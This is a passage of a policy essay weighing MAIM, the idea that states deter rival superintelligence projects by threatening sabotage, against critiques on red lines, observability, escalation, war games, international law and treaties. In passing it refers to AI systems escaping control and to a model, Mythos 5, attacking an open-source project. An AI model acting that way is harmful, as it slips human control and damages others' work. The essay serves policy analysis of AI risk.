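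One argument for acting alone concerns superintelligence, meaning AI vastly better than people at nearly all cognitive tasks. A state that built it first and kept control could dominate its rivals, perhaps even neutralising their nuclear weapons. If the state lost control, its rivals might be destroyed along with it. Both outcomes threaten the rivals' survival, so they have reason to stop the project before it succeeds.

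Under MAIM, any capable state could sabotage another's project. The United States and China are the main candidates, but Russia might have even more reason to act because it has less chance of winning the race. The response would escalate from spying to sabotage to military attack. The trigger is very broad, since a state can expect its project to be disabled "if any rival believes it poses an unacceptable risk".

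Hendrycks and colleagues consider an "intelligence recursion" especially dangerous. This is when AI systems carry out AI research without people. In their example, a company makes 10,000 copies of a system that does world-class research at 100 times human speed. Even if this speeds up progress only tenfold, the company makes a decade of progress in a year, which leaves little time to check the results.

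Hendrycks and colleagues expect stability because large AI projects are much easier to damage than to protect. Building a data centre deep underground could take three to five times as long as building a normal one, and rivals could interfere in the meantime. A government that understood this would not begin a bid for dominance, because it would expect to fail. This would work without a treaty as long as governments recognised their situation. Hendrycks and colleagues see the standoff as temporary, but they want governments to maintain it deliberately by explaining in advance how they would escalate, placing data centres away from cities, and allowing inspections that distinguish dangerous projects from ordinary AI services.

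### Does a different trigger avoid the disagreement?

MAIM targets bids for dominance rather than unsafe behaviours, which removes some disputes over what counts as unsafe. China would object to an American monopoly on superintelligence even if the system were perfectly safe, so it would not need to agree with the United States about deception, self-replication or loss of control.

For the same reason, MAIM would be a poor way to enforce safety norms. Almost everyone would consider Mythos 5's attack on an open-source project unsafe, but it gave no country a path to dominance. Under MAIM, a rival would also have little reason to interfere with a reckless company in a minor country unless the company's system might escape control. But a state that took every precaution could still be attacked for being too far ahead.

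The trigger also shifts much of the disagreement to other questions. Governments would have to judge how close a project was to superintelligence, how large a lead it would create, and what its owners intended, and they could easily disagree on each. Because the belief of "any rival" is enough to meet the trigger, the most alarmed government decides, which is the situation behind the unilateralist's curse.

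Governments may also differ on whether superintelligence is coming. Delaney notes in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* that a larger share of influential people in China than in the United States seem sceptical that today's language models will lead to it. If the Chinese government doesn't believe in the danger, it won't threaten anyone over it. MAIM therefore needs governments to agree on the stakes, but not on a list of unsafe behaviours.

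### The dispute over red lines

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit organisation that wants to halt the development of superintelligence, accepts the premise that states will try to stop a rival from building it. But MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025) lists seven conditions for successful deterrence and finds MAIM weakest on the three that concern red lines. The state making the threat must choose a line that its rival has to cross to get what it wants, and must be able to see when the rival crosses it and to explain the line clearly.

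According to MIRI, an intelligence recursion does not meet these conditions well. It comes so late that there may be little time to respond, and AI's share of research will probably rise gradually, so no single step looks like the violation. An earlier limit on capabilities would prohibit harmless projects, because a model that gets better at ordinary programming usually gets better at AI research too. Developers can also improve a model considerably after its initial training, in ways they did not foresee.

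In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*, Wildeford and Delaney similarly argue that everyone can recognise a nuclear attack, but no equivalent event marks the point at which an AI project becomes intolerable. A state could therefore advance in small steps, none of which would seem worth going to war over.

Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, reply that a fleet of AI systems designing their successors without people is a clear enough line, and that by most projections it would take months or years to produce superintelligence. They add that deterrence can work without precise lines. For example, American generals have suggested that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack could bring a nuclear response, and no rival has tested how destructive it would have to be. They argue that governments could clarify their limits by talking, and that if talking failed,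 an early act of sabotage would show what those limits were.

The cyberattack example is less reassuring than it looks, because a country that shuts down another's power grid knows it has attacked someone, even if it misjudges the response, while a company that hands more of its research to AI may not think it is threatening anyone. When Anthropic discussed its own threshold for faster AI research in November 2026, it described its position in two ways, and a foreign government could have believed the more alarming one. A government that learned what the limit was only by suffering sabotage might see the sabotage as an unprovoked attack.

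### What rivals can observe

MAIM also depends on each rival knowing roughly what the other is doing. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) describes two ways this could fail. The United States might see China stockpiling advanced chips for a national cloud service, mistake this for a race to superintelligence, and order an unnecessary attack. Or it might miss an important new method until it was too late.

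Chips and data centres are the easiest to watch, but they are imperfect guides to progress. The Chinese company DeepSeek surprised American officials in January 2025 with a model that needed much less computing power than they expected. Anthropic later disclosed that most of its 2026 models also needed little computing power. AI Frontiers adds that progress may come in bursts and that many laboratories are involved. It also warns that the spying needed to monitor a rival looks much like the spying needed to copy its work. Each side would have an incentive to hide its progress and might attack first for fear that the other was about to.

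Hendrycks and Khoja accept that poor information makes conflict more likely, but say that the race to superintelligence creates this problem whether or not anyone adopts MAIM, and that inspections and agreed escalation steps would reduce it. This is a fair reply to the charge that MAIM creates the danger, but a government that has announced its readiness to sabotage projects gives every rival a new reason for secrecy. MIRI also finds it circular to use such threats to obtain inspections, because a threat tied to a red line is hard to make credible before inspectors can see whether anyone has crossed it.

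### Whether sabotage would deter or escalate

Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr criticised MAIM in *Seeking Stability in the Competition for AI Advantage*, published by the research organisation RAND. They called the threat of sabotage "unilateral and coercive", and argued that it might not deter anyone. A state would lose about as much by giving up its project as by having a rival destroy it, so it may as well try.

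A simple calculation shows how strong this argument is and where it stops. Suppose superintelligence is worth 100 points to a state, the project costs 5, and abandoning the race is worth 0 because the rival would stop too. Let q be the chance that the rival disables the project in time and p the chance that a completed project escapes control, which costs the state 300 points. Racing is then worth

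(1 − q) × [(1 − p) × 100 − p × 300] − 5

| Chance that the state expects to lose control (p) | Chance of successful sabotage needed to deter it (q) |
|---|---|
| 0 | 95% |
| 10% | 92% |
| 20% | 75% |
| 25% | None, because racing is not worthwhile |

A state that sees no danger of losing control of AI will race unless sabotage is almost certain to work, but the same state would hold back without any threat of sabotage if it put that danger at 25 percent. The figures depend on the assumed payoffs, but they show that disagreement about loss of control affects even a strategy based on force.

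MIRI doubts that sabotage could be close to 95 percent reliable. Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's enrichment programme, probably affected only 11 percent of the centrifuges it could have reached. MIRI expects sabotage mainly to delay AI projects. To deter a determined state, rivals would probably have to threaten other things it values, which makes a wider war more likely. Wildeford and Delaney point out that the threat of retaliation might deter the saboteur instead. A 2018 American nuclear policy document left open a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack, and China might rather risk American dominance than nuclear war.

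Hendrycks and Khoja answer that a bid for total dominance is the coercive act, and that disrupting it is self-defence. They add that sabotage can be useful even if it doesn't stop a project, because the threat of it forces a state to spend money on protection and steers it towards less alarming methods. Critics object that hardly anyone regards building advanced AI as aggression. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that norms will adapt to strategic realities, and that mutual assured destruction would also have sounded absurd in 1930.

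Norms may well change, but not necessarily as Hendrycks and Khoja expect. Wildeford and Delaney note that governments now treat training AI as normal and firing missiles at data centres as outrageous. If only the countries that had fallen behind came to think otherwise, their view would look like an excuse. The claim of self-defence has a similar weakness because both sides can make it. Each could describe its own project as protection against the other's bid for dominance and its own sabotage as defensive.

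Delaney estimates a 70 percent chance that China would expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone built superintelligence. If China did expect this, he gives a 60 percent chance that it would delay American AI by at least six months through sabotage or attack. If it did, he gives a 60 percent chance that the United States would back down instead of risking a world war. Multiplying these estimates gives MAIM about a 25 percent chance of working as described, and implies about a 17 percent chance that China attacks and the United States does not back down. The figures are one person's judgement, but they show that MAIM could fail by causing a conflict as well as by failing to prevent a race.

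Some of the critics have since proposed alternatives. Mazarr's *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* recommends mutual restraint, reassurance and resilience instead of threats of preventive war. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) proposes making American AI infrastructure more resilient, so that rivals have less reason to attack it. Hendrycks and colleagues would oppose at least some of this, because the balance they describe depends on projects remaining vulnerable.

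### Models and war games

RAND's *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* models the race between the United States and China as a game. Cooperation brings the highest economic growth, but in the basic version, a prisoner's dilemma played once, both states sabotage each other. Adding repeated play, powerful new weapons or the option of striking first makes the rivalry worse. The result supports the prediction that states would turn to sabotage, but not the hope that the threat of sabotage would restrain them.

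War games offer similar evidence. Axios' *Seeing the future of AI* (2025) describes Intelligence Rising, a tabletop game that a group of academics has been developing since 2019. Players act as government leaders and company executives while AI advances. After 43 games, the senior facilitators reported that disruptions to the chip supply slowed AI progress but didn't stop it, and were destabilising.

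MIRI reports a similar pattern from tabletop exercises. The American and Chinese teams commonly sabotaged each other's projects, which slowed both without stopping them. MIRI's writer had not seen even military strikes halt AI development in a game. But a game's designers decide how well sabotage works, so this result partly reflects their assumptions. Players also risk nothing by escalating.

RAND has run exercises on a larger scale. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes their design. Participants face a scenario that is both an acute crisis for the United States and a sign of where AI may be heading. Someone playing the National Security Adviser then leads them in working out what it means. According to Rich Girven, RAND ran 52 sessions in a year, with nine scenarios and more than 1,400 player-hours. Each session lasts two hours, so about 13 people took part at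 a time. The format is better for showing how Americans might reason in a crisis than for predicting how Beijing would respond.

### The law on preventive force

International law gives MAIM little support. According to Terranova's *Protecting State Sovereignty in the Age of Emerging Technologies*, lawyers who accept self-defence against an imminent attack disagree about what "imminent" means, and some expect the meaning to change with new threats. A training run that might produce a dangerous system months later would count as an imminent attack only under a very broad reading of the term. Buchanan and Keohane, like most authorities, treat preventive force as illegal unless the Security Council authorises it.

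A state does not commit an armed attack by growing more powerful. In 1986, in a case Nicaragua brought against the United States, the International Court of Justice held that international law limits a state's armaments only by rules the state has accepted. A state that has signed no treaty on AI has therefore broken no general rule merely by trying to build the most powerful system.

A private company or criminal group, rather than a government, might cause the harm. Some states claim a right to use force against a group in another country, without that country's consent, if the group has carried out an armed attack from there and the country is "unwilling or unable" to stop it. The United States relied on this doctrine when it killed Osama bin Laden in Pakistan in 2011. Many lawyers reject the doctrine. Terranova would drop "unable", fearing that powerful states would use that condition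 against poor countries that lack the means to stop AI-enabled attacks.

Some states use the "unwilling or unable" doctrine to justify force against attackers based in another country that won't or can't stop them. If country A refuses to shut down a company's AI system because its experts consider the system safe, country B could call country A "unwilling". The doctrine has no obvious way to distinguish a government that shelters attackers from one that honestly disagrees about the risk. It applies only if an armed attack has happened, which excludes most of the cases people worry about. An AI agent that stole hospital records would probably not meet that test, whereas one that killed patients by disabling equipment might. Lawyers would still have to decide whether harm that nobody intended counts as an armed attack.

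An older case suggests how a court might treat a country that acts alone on a real grievance. In 1946, mines in Albanian waters damaged two British warships and killed 44 sailors. Britain then swept those waters for mines without Albania's permission to collect evidence. The International Court of Justice held Albania responsible for the deaths, because it must have known about the mines and had not warned anyone. It also held that the British minesweeping violated Albania's sovereignty. By the same reasoning, country A could owe compensation for harm caused by a runaway AI system it had failed to control or report, and country B could still break the law by entering country A's networks to investigate.

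### A treaty that authorises force

A treaty could give force a firmer legal basis by obtaining consent in advance. MIRI cites a 2023 article by its co-founder, Eliezer Yudkowsky, who called for an international halt to the most advanced AI development and said countries should be willing to destroy a "rogue datacenter" by air strike. In MIRI's 2025 draft treaty, the parties would accept penalties for violations, up to sabotage and military action.

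| Proposal | What triggers force | Who decides | Has the target consented? |
|---|---|---|---|
| MAIM | A rival believes a project poses an unacceptable risk | Any capable rival | No |
| Buchanan and Keohane | Evidence of a planned wrong that would cause sudden, massive violations of human rights | The Security Council or, if it is blocked, a coalition of democracies | No |
| MIRI's draft treaty | A violation of the treaty | The parties, under the treaty | Yes, if it is a party |

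A treaty would settle much of the disagreement over the rule before anyone used force. In its critique of MAIM, MIRI recommends applying limits much earlier, when advanced chips are made or large amounts of computing power are gathered. Inspectors could count chips and measure computing power without judging models or motives, though such a treaty would also forbid or delay many useful systems. Hendrycks and colleagues agree that states will break AI treaties that aren't backed by force, but they doubt that a voluntary halt would ever be credible, because armies want some of the capabilities it would ban.

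Once a treaty made a training run unlawful, other parties could respond with peaceful countermeasures, which MAIM alone would not justify. The legality of military force is more doubtful, because the UN Charter overrides other treaties and a government that had consented to the use of force might withdraw its consent when an attack was imminent. The African Union's founding treaty lets it intervene in a member state to stop genocide, war crimes and crimes against humanity. But in 2016, when Burundi's government objected to a proposed force, African leaders decided not to send one without the government's agreement.

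Parties can also disagree about what they authorised. In 1960, Britain, Greece and Turkey guaranteed the constitution of newly independent Cyprus, and each reserved the right to take "action" to restore it if the others would not act jointly. Turkey relied on this clause when it invaded in 1974, after a coup backed by the Greek military government. Turkey said that "action" included military force, which Cyprus disputed, and Turkish troops are still on the island. An AI treaty would need to specify what its members could attack, who had to approve, and when they had to stop.

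Even a well-drafted treaty would not bind a country that refused to sign it. If the treaty's members agreed to launch air strikes on that country's data centres, they would be acting without its consent or the Security Council's approval. They would have settled their disagreements with one another, but not with the country most likely to disagree with them.
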